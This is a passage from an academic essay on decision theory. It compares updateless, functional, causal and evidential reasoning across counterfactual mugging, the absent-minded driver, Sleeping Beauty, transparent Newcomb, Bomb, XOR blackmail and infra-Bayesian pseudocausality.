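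Demski accepts this consequence. He suggests that an agent can be uncertain about what it values, and that some facts about the world can be treated as part of that uncertainty. An agent that wants utility in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be, can count the result of the toss among those facts. It may then refuse to pay on tails without any failure of shared purpose. An agent should be fully updateless if its values are settled in advance, and fully updateful if it treats every fact as bearing on its values. Requiring shared purpose therefore rules out self-defeating agents of both kinds, but whether an agent should pay on tails depends on what its purpose was.

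Nesov has questioned whether a UDT agent makes several decisions that could share a purpose. It makes one choice, of a policy, and everything it does afterwards carries out that choice. Its individual acts can look senseless by its own utility function, as handing over $100 on tails does. Yet a standard reason for maximising expected utility is that an agent's many decisions ought to cohere. If there is only one decision, it has nothing to cohere with, and Nesov concludes that the agent has no reason to rank policies by expected utility. The expected gain of $4,950 from paying would then not be a reason to pay.

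A proponent can answer that the usual axioms for expected utility constrain an agent's preferences among gambles at one time, so they can apply to an agent that chooses only once. This answer defends using the formula for an agent that ranks policies before the toss, but an agent that first ranks them after learning that the coin landed tails can satisfy the same axioms while giving heads no weight.

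## When the agent may be the predictor's simulation

Seeing tails may not prove that the coin landed tails. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, as in the two-call program, then when the coin lands heads, the copy also seems to see tails and to be asked for $100. The agent can't tell whether it is the real agent in the tails branch or the copy in the heads branch, so it may be a mistake to give heads no weight.

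This is the most physical reply to the teleportation charge. The agent may already be in the heads branch, as the predictor's simulation, so it does not need to teleport there.

### Paying as an ordinary cause

Suppose Omega runs one copy on heads and none on tails, and the copy thinks and feels as the real agent would. Exactly one agent then sees tails however the coin lands, the copy on heads and the real agent on tails, so seeing tails is no evidence of how the coin landed. The agent should give credence 1/2 to being the real agent and 1/2 to being the copy. This is a self-locating belief, a belief about which possible instance of oneself one is.

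If the agent is the copy, paying causes Omega to predict payment and hand over $10,000. If it is the real agent, paying loses $100. CDT therefore values paying at

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

which is the ex ante figure. Yet this agent has updated on everything it has seen, and has counted only what its act causes. FDT credits one decision with both effects at once, the loss on tails and the prize on heads. Here the act has only one of those effects, and the agent doesn't know which.

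The idea that the agent may be the predictor's simulation is older than UDT. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces it to Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006, who applied it to Newcomb's problem. If a CDT agent assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation, it values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

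At Nesov's stakes, a credence of about 1% in being the copy is enough to justify paying. The same threshold applies to the share of quantum worlds in which the coin landed heads. If the prize were $101, the credence would have to exceed about 49.8%.

The reply also works for the version of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma in which Omega asks for $100 on heads and $9,000 on tails. An agent that seems to see tails may be the copy that Omega runs on heads, so paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 9,000 = $500. The agent also pays on heads, so it ends with $9,900 on heads or $1,000 on tails, the same as an agent that chose a whole policy.

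All this assumes that the copy wants money for the real agent. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that defends taking one box on these grounds, states this assumption and admits that the theory may fail there. The post adds that a designer would at least want to build an agent this way. That is true, but a designer would also want to build an agent that pays Omega, so the remark will not persuade someone who rejects arguments from design.

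Suppose the copy values a dollar for the real agent at *c* times a dollar for itself, and minds losing a simulated $100 as much as the real agent would mind losing a real $100. Paying then has an expected value of 0.5 × (10,000*c* − 100) − 0.5 × 100, which is positive when *c* is above 0.02. A wholly selfish copy refuses to pay, and so does the real agent, because it reasons in the same way.

This requires less of the agent than caring about a branch that did not happen. If the agent is the copy, the coin really landed heads, and the person who receives the $10,000 exists in the same branch. The agent only needs to want a particular person to have money in the actual branch, whichever branch that is. Only an agent whose concern is for "whoever is thinking this" has a reason to refuse to pay.

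### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists have studied this sort of ignorance in a case that involves no predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't plan to drive past the first and turn off at the second.

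Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability *p*² and home with probability *p*(1 − *p*):

V(*p*) = *p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3.

Now he comes to an exit. Over 300 nights of following this plan, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so he should give credence 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now picks a new *p* for the rest of the trip. His expected payoff is 4*p* − 3*p*² if he is at the first exit and *p* + 4(1 − *p*) if he is at the second. Weighted by 3/5 and 2/5, the total is highest at *p* = 1/3. So he wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing, since he always knew that he would come to an exit. The only plan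 he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, but its expected payoff from the bar is only about 1.19.

In this calculation, his choice at one exit determines what he does at the next. A CDT agent would instead hold his behaviour at the other exit constant and consider only what his present act causes. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 should he meet another exit, continuing at the first exit is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.

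| Act now | At the first exit (credence 3/5) | At the second exit (credence 2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |

The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to change the plan he made in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein proved more generally that an agent who reasons this way at each point of choice expects no gain from deviating from the plan that was best at the outset. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, concluded that the considerations differ between planning and acting but that there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein were less sure. They found some appeal in both ways of reasoning at the exit but thought neither was universally valid.

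The driver calculates a value of 8/5 at an exit, compared with 4/3 in the bar. The value at the exit is higher because it averages over visits to exits, so trips that reach the second exit count twice, and those trips have higher average payoffs. In counterfactual mugging, both calculations gave $4,950 because each branch contained exactly one agent that saw tails. In general, calculating from inside the situation supports the same act but can give it a different value.

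It may also support worse acts. If the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, always continuing is best. But a driver who expects to exit every time will conclude that he is at the first exit, and that if he continued he would exit at the second and get 0. So he exits and gets 1. More generally, Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that, for agents that act on their current observation alone, being stable under this kind of reasoning is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be the one UDT would choose.

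Later work has kept the stability test partly because the best plan can be hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that even approximating the best plan can be hard, so it studies stable plans instead. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the idea to many players and shows that a stable set of strategies always exists. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a special case in which an absent-minded person responds to offers, and proves that she can reach exactly the same equilibria by reasoning at the moment of choice as by committing beforehand.

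### Counting the copies

The driver's credence of 3/5 came from counting visits. Sleeping Beauty is the usual case for comparing this rule with its rival. Beauty goes to sleep and someone tosses a coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and the second time she has no memory of the first. "Halfers" think that on waking she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because on average only one in three wakings happens on heads.

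Thirding generalises to a formula. If #(*s*) is the number of times the agent is in position *s*, then

P(*s*) = E[#(*s*)] / Σ E[#(*s′*)]

where E is the expected number and the sum runs over every position the agent might be in. Philosophers also call this the self-indication assumption, the "SIA" of Taylor's title.

A halfer driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 gives the first exit a credence of 2/3, because one trip in three ends there and he splits the remaining credence evenly between the two exits. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he abandons the best plan and always continues. Piccione and Rubinstein's agreement result therefore depends on thirding. They also found that a halfer will accept a losing series of bets. Suppose Beauty can take a bet each time she wakes. The bet wins $1.10 if she wakes only once and loses $1 if she wakes twice. A halfer takes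 it every time and loses 45 cents on average, while a thirder declines. Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about which rule was right.

In counterfactual mugging, the choice of rule starts to matter when Omega runs more than one copy of the agent. Suppose that on heads Omega runs *k* copies and uses the answer of one picked at random. Each copy then has a 1/*k* chance of being the one whose answer Omega uses. The table shows the value that a CDT agent assigns to paying.

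| Copies on heads | Thirder's credence in being a copy | Thirder's value of paying | Halfer's value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| 10 | 10/11 | +$900 | +$450 |
| 100 | 100/101 | +$98 | $0 |
| 200 | 200/201 | +$49 | −$25 |

As the number of copies rises, the thirder becomes more confident that it is one, but each copy matters less. These effects cancel, so the thirder pays regardless of the number. The halfer's credence in being a copy stays at 1/2, so it refuses when there are more than 100 copies, even though the extra copies don't change what the real agent stands to gain.

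A halfer can fix this by using EDT. Its own payment is evidence that all the copies pay, so paying is worth $4,950 whatever *k* is. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* studies CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halfing, and the best plan is stable in both. But with 200 copies, an EDT agent that used thirding would pay $100 for a prize of only $10, because it is nearly certain to be a copy and treats its payment as a sign that every copy pays.

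The number of copies isn't always the source of disagreement. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers a predictor that runs two simulations, where both main rules give credence 2/3 to being in a simulation. The rules disagree in another scheme, where the agent doesn't know which simulation the predictor starts with. The post adds that with a thousandfold prize even a small credence would be enough, so the exact figure often doesn't matter.

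Suppose Omega runs several copies of the agent and rewards it only if all of them would pay. An agent that expects to refuse will reason that if it is a copy, the others will refuse too, so paying will achieve nothing, and if it is real, paying will lose it $100. Refusing is therefore stable, just as exiting was for the driver with the altered payoffs. Paying is also stable, and far better, but an agent that expects to refuse can't reach the better policy by changing its act at a single point. UDT avoids this problem because it compares the policies directly.

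### Predictors that don't run exact copies

Every predictor discussed so far has run the agent and copied its answer. Cooper and colleagues asked how far the approach can go when the connection between predictor and agent is looser. In their framework, the agent has a policy, which may involve chance, and the world contains "dependants", such as predictors or twins, whose policies are functions of the agent's.

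Their main example concerns two bank robbers, Dorothea and her twin Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only she defects, she gets 5, and if only she cooperates, she gets 0. A drug makes Theodora face the choice twice without remembering, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

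F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora behaves exactly as she would if, each time she woke, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6, though she isn't literally simulating anyone. Over two wakings, she would run six simulations. By thirding, Dorothea therefore gives credence 6/7 to being one of the simulations and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

Evaluated from outside, Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. That policy is stable from inside, as the approach implies. Always defecting is also stable and is worth about 2.08. The only other stable policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.36, which is worth about 1.68, the lowest value of any policy. The reasoning can therefore justify either the best policy or the worst to an agent that already expects to follow it.

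What the authors could prove depends on the shape of the function.

| How the dependant's policy varies with the agent's | Result |
|---|---|
| As a polynomial with no negative coefficients | A finite number of simulated acts reproduces it exactly, and every ex ante best policy is stable for a CDT agent |
| Continuously | Simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some series of stable policies for the approximations approaches the ex ante best |
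| Differentiably (with a definite slope everywhere) | Simulations can match it close to the agent's own policy, and every ex ante best policy is stable |
| With sudden jumps | In some problems no reasonable self-locating belief makes the ex ante best policy stable |

An Omega that rewarded only agents certain to pay, and treated a 99.9% chance of paying as a refusal, would fall in the last row. "Reasonable" there means that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks that its act makes the same act by that copy more likely, and gives no credence to being something that has no chance of existing. The positive results also require each dependant to randomise afresh every time it acts, a condition that Cooper and colleagues show is necessary.

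Another rule, Generalised Generalised Thirding, applies in the differentiable case and is defined without reference to simulations. It weights each dependant by how strongly that dependant's policy responds to a small change in the agent's policy. Many sets of weights satisfy the definition, but the choice among them does not affect which policies are stable.

The choice of analysis does affect what the agent believes. In another version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes a drug that may confuse her, and Theodora's behaviour is related to the drugged Dorothea's by a square root, which no finite number of simulated acts can reproduce. Cooper and colleagues analyse this version in three ways. In the first, they approximate Theodora with a growing number of simulations, and Dorothea's credence in being one of them approaches 1. In the second, they use simulations that match Theodora only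 close to Dorothea's own policy, and her credence in being Theodora is 2/3. In the third, they use Generalised Generalised Thirding with weights they choose, and that credence is 5/6. All three lead her to cooperate (the first once there are enough simulations), which is the best policy. The numbers are useful in the calculation, but they are hard to interpret as beliefs about where Dorothea is, because whether you are your sister is a question about the world, and its probability shouldn't depend on a free choice of weights.

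### When nobody is inside the prediction

Omega may not need a copy of the agent to make its prediction. In the two-call program, the agent's decision function was a single line, and anyone can see what it returns without running it. Similarly, a friend can know that you will pay without simulating your deliberation. If Omega predicts like this, nothing in the heads branch has the agent's experiences. An agent that sees tails therefore knows that the coin landed tails, so CDT refuses to pay. UDT still pays, because Omega's prediction still depends on the agent's policy.

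Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could identify with the prediction anyway. Perhaps whether you might be something should depend only on how it behaves, in which case anything certain to act as you do counts as a copy of you. This leaves the calculations unchanged but removes the reply's main appeal, which was that a conscious agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation. An agent that is sure it is conscious, and sure that Omega's notes about it are not, can tell that it isn't the notes.

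The difficulty is clearest when the agent has a distinguishing mark. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. Each twin can see which one she is, so ordinary self-locating uncertainty disappears and CDT defects, even though the twins' choices are as closely connected as before. To recover cooperation, Cooper and colleagues let an agent give credence to being someone whose observations differ from its own. A twin who sees red shoes would then have to give some credence to being the twin in blue.

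Telling the agent that it is real may not help it determine whether it is. If the agent would refuse on hearing this, Omega can predict the refusal by simulation only if it tells the copy the same thing. An agent that knows how Omega works then learns nothing from the message. The message is informative only if Omega gives it only to real agents or predicts by some means other than simulation.

Nesov's original case seems to include such a message. Omega is perfectly honest, and it tells the agent that the coin landed tails. A copy on heads that heard this would be told something false. If Omega must also be honest with its copies, as Demski's rule that a predictor may not deceive the agent it imagines would require, then only an agent in the tails branch can hear the message. A CDT agent that hears it would then keep its $100, however large the prize on heads would have been.

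## Situations that the agent's own policy rules out

An agent that pays Omega on tails still sees tails in half of all games. In other problems, the best policy includes an instruction for a situation that never arises if the agent follows the policy and the predictor is right. The instruction looks absurd to anyone in that situation, and its only benefit is to keep the agent out of it. An agent that ends up there anyway has to decide whether to follow the instruction even though it has already failed to do that.

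### Two transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Suppose the small box holds $1,000, and Omega puts $1 million in the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind if it saw that the large one was empty. The agent sees that the large box is empty. An agent following CDT or EDT would take the $1,000, since otherwise it gets nothing, but an agent following UDT would leave it.

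Let *L* be the sum that may be in the large box, *s* the sum in the small one, and *e* the probability that Omega predicts wrongly. An agent that sees a full large box should take both, because this Omega takes no account of what the agent does then. That leaves two policies for the empty box:

V(leave the small box) = (1 − *e*)(*L* + *s*)

V(take the small box) = (1 − *e*)*s* + *e*(*L* + *s*) = *s* + *eL*

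Suppose an agent's policy is to leave the small box if the large one is empty and to take both otherwise. It gets both sums when Omega predicts correctly and nothing when Omega is wrong. An agent that always takes both boxes gets only the small sum when Omega is right, and both sums when Omega is wrong. If Omega errs with probability *e*, and the large and small sums are *L* and *s*, the first policy has the higher expected payoff before Omega fills the boxes when (1 − 2*e*)*L* > *es*.

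| Error rate *e* | Value of leaving | Value of taking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | $990,990 | $11,000 |
| 0.1 | $900,900 | $101,000 |
| 0.4 | $600,600 | $401,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $501,000 |

An agent with the better policy sees an empty box and gets nothing in about one game in a hundred if the error rate is 1%, and never sees an empty box if the error rate is zero.

The advice depends on which situation Omega asks about. Demski used the empty-box version to illustrate UDT, and a commenter said he had the example wrong. The commenter's Omega asks what the agent would do on seeing the large box *full*, as in the version where the early fix for the happy dance fails. Against that Omega, the agent should take only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. Leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box would gain nothing in any branch, because Omega never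 considered what the agent would do on seeing the box empty.

The commenter is right about that version, but Demski had already noted that there are several. Omega might predict the agent's choice in either situation or both, or fill the box with a probability equal to its confidence that the agent will leave the small one. UDT therefore doesn't recommend leaving the small box in every version. In the full-box version, the agent leaves it in a good situation that its policy helps to bring about, and still gets a million dollars, whereas in the empty-box version it would be leaving the small box in a bad situation that its policy is meant to prevent.

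### A bomb in the free box

MacAskill's critique of FDT contains a much more painful case of the second kind, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box, and she left a note saying so. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left-hand box, she would have left both boxes empty. She is wrong once in 10^24 predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never deal with a predictor again.

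Under FDT and UDT, the agent should take the bomb. Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss the agent would consider as bad as its own death, and assume that the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. An agent that would take the left-hand box regardless dies only if the predictor errs, so its policy has an expected cost of *D*/10^24. An agent that would pay to avoid the bomb almost always finds one and pays $100. Taking the bomb is therefore the better policy in advance unless *D* is more than about $10^26, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If the agent valued its life at $10 million, taking the bomb would still be the better policy with a predictor that erred once in 200,000 cases, since the expected cost would be $50.

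The objection is that the agent can see the bomb. If it is the kind of agent that takes the left-hand box, it knows that the predictor has made her one mistake. It could pay $100 to live, but it burns to death to follow a policy that saves $100 in branches where the predictor was right, knowing that it isn't in one of them. Unlike the agent in counterfactual mugging, which gives up a small sum for a large one elsewhere, this agent gives up its life, and the only reason in favour of the exchange is that it happens so rarely.

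Schwarz makes the same objection with lower stakes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz replies that you have already received one, and that avoiding blackmail altogether "isn't on the table". He stipulates that nothing similar will ever happen to you again, and that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so an agent following FDT could be in this position.

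Schwarz also finds it odd that FDT evaluates refusal by scenarios in which the agent doesn't refuse. The advantage of refusing comes from cases in which no threat arrives, so there is nothing to refuse. He concedes that calling the advice insane is not much of an argument, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

In his Procreation case, which doesn't need an astronomically small error rate, an agent is deciding whether to have children and is sure that they would make its life miserable. It has reason to believe that its father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist. So if it values even a miserable existence highly enough, FDT recommends having children. The agent already exists, and staying childless can't change that, yet by following FDT it accepts a lifetime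 of misery to support a policy that would have produced it. A proponent can doubt that a father and child ever deliberate in exactly the same way, which makes the case unlikely but doesn't explain why FDT's advice would be good if the case arose.

UDT's advice in Bomb depends heavily on the case's stipulations. Someone who actually found a bomb and a note would wonder whether the bomb had anything to do with a prediction. Let *r* be the agent's prior probability that somebody puts a bomb in the left-hand box whatever the agent would do. Taking the bomb then has an expected cost of about *rD*. If a life is valued at $10 million, a UDT agent pays the $100 as soon as *r* exceeds one in 100,000. Most people would surely put *r* higher than that for any predictor they could actually meet, so some of the horror at UDT's advice may come from doubting that the bomb depends on a prediction, a doubt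 that a UDT agent would share. But MacAskill is entitled to set *r* to zero, and UDT then tells the agent to take the left-hand box and burn.

### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares gives a general answer to objections about situations that a policy is supposed to prevent. It appears in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, his edited email exchange with an unnamed correspondent, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. He claims that the whole point of running a decision theory is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely. In his view, an agent has done well if its way of choosing makes the description of a terrible situation contradict itself. He was not replying to MacAskill, and the exchange doesn't discuss Bomb.

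His first example, a version of the cosmic-ray case, shows that even a CDT agent's policy can rule out a situation. An agent can take $1 or $100, and it knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray has hit its brain, which would mean a hospital bill of $1,000. An EDT agent takes the $1, which is consistent with this description. A CDT agent takes the $100 whether or not a ray has hit it, which makes the description false. A CDT agent therefore cannot face this problem, and nobody would call that a defect of CDT.

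His other main example is XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house has no termites and she would pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she would refuse.

| Her policy | House has termites | House has no termites |
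|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If one house in a hundred has termites, paying costs her $10,990 on average and refusing costs her $10,000. CDT and FDT refuse. EDT pays, because a homeowner who receives the letter and pays has no termites.

Soares's correspondent agreed that refusing was the best strategy at the start, but thought the homeowner should pay once the letter had come. Soares replied that her payment can't affect the termites, only which houses receive letters. He suggested that she reason as if her situation might be inconsistent. She may be holding a letter in a house without termites, a case the predictor has to consider when he works out what she would do. By refusing, she makes that case impossible. Soares writes that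 forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient". Because she would refuse, the predictor never sends her a letter if her house is sound.

The correspondent also suspected that decision problems that involve perfect predictors contradict themselves, and that a theory's answers to them don't matter. Soares answered that whenever a deterministic agent chooses, the options it doesn't take are impossible. In his view, choosing always consists of making the worse options inconsistent.

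This answer works well if the predictor is perfect. An agent that would take the left-hand box then never sees a bomb in it, so the critic's story, in which this agent looks at the bomb and knowingly burns, can't happen. An agent that would leave the small box on seeing the large one empty always finds the large one full. Neither policy makes anyone worse off in any branch, so even an agent that cares only about the actual branch can adopt them without reservation. The same isn't true of counterfactual mugging, where the agent that pays loses $100 on tails.

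If the predictor can err, however, the agent's policy makes the bad situation improbable rather than contradictory. Soares says that the argument from XOR blackmail still holds if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and probably even at 51% if the stakes are high enough. He is right that the ranking of policies doesn't depend on a perfect predictor, as the table for transparent Newcomb also illustrates. But in Bomb, the agent that burns is in a consistent situation, which occurs once in 10^24 cases. To say that its policy "would've worked" now means that it would almost certainly have worked. The critic doesn't dispute those odds but asks why someone who can see that the policy has failed should act on them.

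Soares's correspondent made much the same point, arguing that FDT might be best ex ante, but that someone who cares about their own life from now on should respond to the news by doing whatever is now best for them. Soares answered partly with a case called retrocausal blackmail, from his work with Fallenstein. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each, unless the system pays him $100 million to stop it. He releases it only if he becomes confident that the system will pay. The system can still rewrite itself before he decides, but a CDT system concludes that this wouldn't affect his decision, because he is reading the old code. He therefore releases the virus, and the CDT system pays. An FDT system would refuse to pay, so he doesn't release the virus.

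In this case, refusing can be better even if the researcher is wrong quite often. If the researcher misjudges the system with probability *e*, a system that would pay loses 100(1 − *e*) million dollars on average and one that would refuse loses 150*e* million, so refusing is better whenever *e* is below 40%. Many people who would never take the bomb will think that the system should refuse, even knowing that it will sometimes suffer the virus for nothing.

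Soares admits that no argument of this kind would persuade a genuine CDT agent, because CDT is internally consistent. He offers the case to people who haven't yet settled on a theory and are willing to judge theories by their more basic intuitions. That is reasonable, but intuitions about Bomb then count as well, and they mostly favour paying the $100. Schwarz suggests a way to keep both verdicts. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with a blackmailer than submit, so its own preferences lead it to refuse. Such an agent could resist the researcher and still avoid the bomb. But this provides no single principle behind the two answers, and it helps only if the agent's designer foresaw what the agent would need to be proud about.

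### Which problems an agent can face

A critic may find Soares's method too convenient, because whenever an agent does badly in some problem, its defenders can say that it would never have been in that problem. Demski tries to state when this defence is legitimate. He starts with the Smoking Lesion, an old objection to EDT. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, so EDT seems to advise against smoking, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. CDT advises smoking.

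But if everyone in the population follows CDT and knows it, everyone smokes, and smoking no longer indicates who has the lesion. If only our agent follows CDT, it smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so the statistics about other people don't apply to it. An agent that knows it follows CDT therefore can't consistently believe the problem's description of it. For this reason, Demski set the problem aside for years. He then noticed that transparent Newcomb, which he found perfectly clear, seems to have a similar defect, since an agent that would leave the small box never sees the large one empty.

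Demski's explanation relies on the designer's view of decision problems. On this view, a problem can run a whole decision procedure in several situations, including imaginary ones, but can't inspect its code. We can insert any procedure into transparent Newcomb and calculate what happens. But if we insert CDT into the Smoking Lesion, the probabilities given to the agent don't match the resulting frequencies. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for an agent when the agent's expectations match what happens. He thinks it's unfair to give an agent false information about its problem and then mark it down for a wrong answer.

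There are at least two ways to make this precise. One is *observation calibration*, which requires, roughly, that the agent's beliefs in a situation match the frequencies that the problem produces when that agent faces it, given the agent's observation. This allows the observation itself to be false. In Transparent Newcomb, which meets the requirement, Omega may work out what the agent would do on seeing a full box when the real box is empty, and the agent that Omega imagines need not suspect anything.

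*Subjective-state calibration* is stricter because it also requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across all the occasions on which the problem runs the agent's decision procedure, including the imaginary ones. An agent that seems to see a full box must assign the right probability to a full box really being there. Omega may still imagine the agent, but only if the agent allows for the possibility that it is imaginary.

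The stricter test favours updateful theories because it ensures that the agent's updated beliefs include whatever it needs to choose well. An agent that knows it may be in Omega's imagination has an ordinary reason to leave the small box, as the simulation reply says. The test excludes problems in which a predictor considers how the agent would respond to seeing something that never happens, and the agent assumes that what it sees is real. Those are the problems that usually motivate UDT.

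Demski prefers observation calibration. The stricter test has to take a side on how to count copies, and under it Omega can alter a problem by idly imagining the agent without acting on the result. He also argues that observation calibration is more general. One can reinterpret essentially any problem that passes the strict test as one that passes the looser test, but the reverse doesn't seem possible without restricting what predictors can do. (He says that he could come round to thinking the two are equally general.)

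Neither test settles whether to judge procedures by their average results, which Demski and Leong disputed. The looser test also reveals a drawback of UDT. UDT finds the procedure with the best average for any problem that passes this test, but it needs a prior that the problem doesn't supply. CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs and values (and, for CDT, its causal information).

Not everyone accepts calibration as a requirement. According to Demski, the philosopher David Lewis thought that a decision theory should be able to advise somewhat irrational agents too, including ones that don't know themselves well. Demski answers that designers don't build flaws into an agent on purpose, and that even an agent that can't inspect its own reasoning should learn from experience how it tends to behave. But he grants that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and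 he thinks calibration is a placeholder for a better theory of what agents can learn.

He thinks it is usually a good sign when a problem isn't calibrated for a procedure, because the procedure will never face that problem. He adds that Soares wrote about making *bad* outcomes inconsistent. If a perfect Omega fills the large box based on what the agent would do on seeing it full, an agent that always takes both boxes never sees it full. That agent has also ruled out a situation, but a good one, and ends up $999,000 poorer.

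Bomb passes the looser test, observation calibration, because the agent's beliefs can match the frequencies. An agent that would take the left-hand box can correctly believe that a predictor this accurate will leave it facing a bomb once in 10^24 cases. A proponent who adopts this test therefore can't dismiss the case as impossible and has to defend taking the left-hand box and burning.

### Branches of probability zero

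Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, formalizes the idea of forcing a contradiction. Kosoy explained its purpose on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. An ordinary Bayesian agent considers a range of hypotheses and learns reliably if one of them is true. But the true hypothesis may be too complicated for the agent to handle. This happens, for example, when the world contains a predictor of the agent, since an agent that could predict its predictor could do the opposite of whatever it was predicted to do.

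An infra-Bayesian hypothesis specifies only some features of the world, and consists of all the probability distributions that have those features. For example, if a hypothesis specifies only that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is zero, it allows every distribution over the odd-numbered bits. The agent ranks policies by their worst expected result over the set, as if an adversary, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, could pick any distribution in it.

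To represent Omega, the agent lets Murphy choose any prediction, right or wrong. It also assumes that if it ever acts contrary to the prediction, it goes to a state of infinite reward, called Nirvana. Omega is accurate, so the agent never sees this happen, and the assumption fits everything it observes. Murphy wants the worst result for the agent and so avoids any prediction that the agent might act against. In the worst case that remains, Omega predicts correctly, and the agent chooses the best policy on that assumption, which is the policy UDT chooses.

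Kosoy said that she first introduced infinite reward as a trick. She and Appel later found that they could replace it with an empty set of distributions, which represents an event that can't happen. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so a contradiction automatically counts as the best possible result. An agent that plans this way tries to make bad outcomes inconsistent, as Soares recommends.

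Whether the method works in transparent Newcomb depends on which situation Omega consults. Suppose Omega consults the empty-box situation, where the agent would leave the small box. If Murphy chooses the wrong prediction, the agent sees that the large box is empty, leaves the small one and reaches Nirvana. Murphy therefore has to predict correctly, and the agent finds a million dollars. Now suppose Omega consults the full-box situation, where the agent would take only the large box. Murphy wrongly predicts that it would take both and leaves the large box empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't prove the prediction wrong. It expects $1,000 whatever it would have done with a full box, so it has no reason to prefer the policy that UDT recommends.

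Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates the cases *pseudocausality*. Informally, as Kosoy told Filan, what happens can't depend on the agent's choices in a counterfactual that has probability zero. *Belief functions and decision theory*, part of their series of posts, gives the exact statement. Let Θ(π) be the set of possibilities that a hypothesis allows if the agent's policy is π. Each possibility is a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* gives weights to the histories that may unfold and *b* is a fixed amount of utility. The condition holds if, for any two policies π and π′,

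if (*m*, *b*) is in Θ(π), and π′ could produce every history to which *m* gives positive weight, then (*m*, *b*) is in Θ(π′).

In other words, if two policies differ only in situations that have no chance of arising under some possibility, that possibility must be open to both or to neither. The full-box problem with a perfect predictor violates this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the large one empty and gets $1,000. A second agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty, but only the large one when it is full. The two policies differ only when the large box is full, so the condition requires that the second agent might also find it empty, whereas a perfect Omega always gives that agent the million.

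Strictly, the empty-box problem also violates the condition. An agent that leaves the small box only when the large one is empty finds a full box, takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. An agent that always takes both could produce the same history, but a perfect Omega never lets it. Adding this missing possibility does not change the worst case, because it gives the second agent a chance of an excellent result, which Murphy would never pick. Kosoy calls such problems *effectively* pseudocausal. Situations of probability zero can still affect the agent, but only in one direction.

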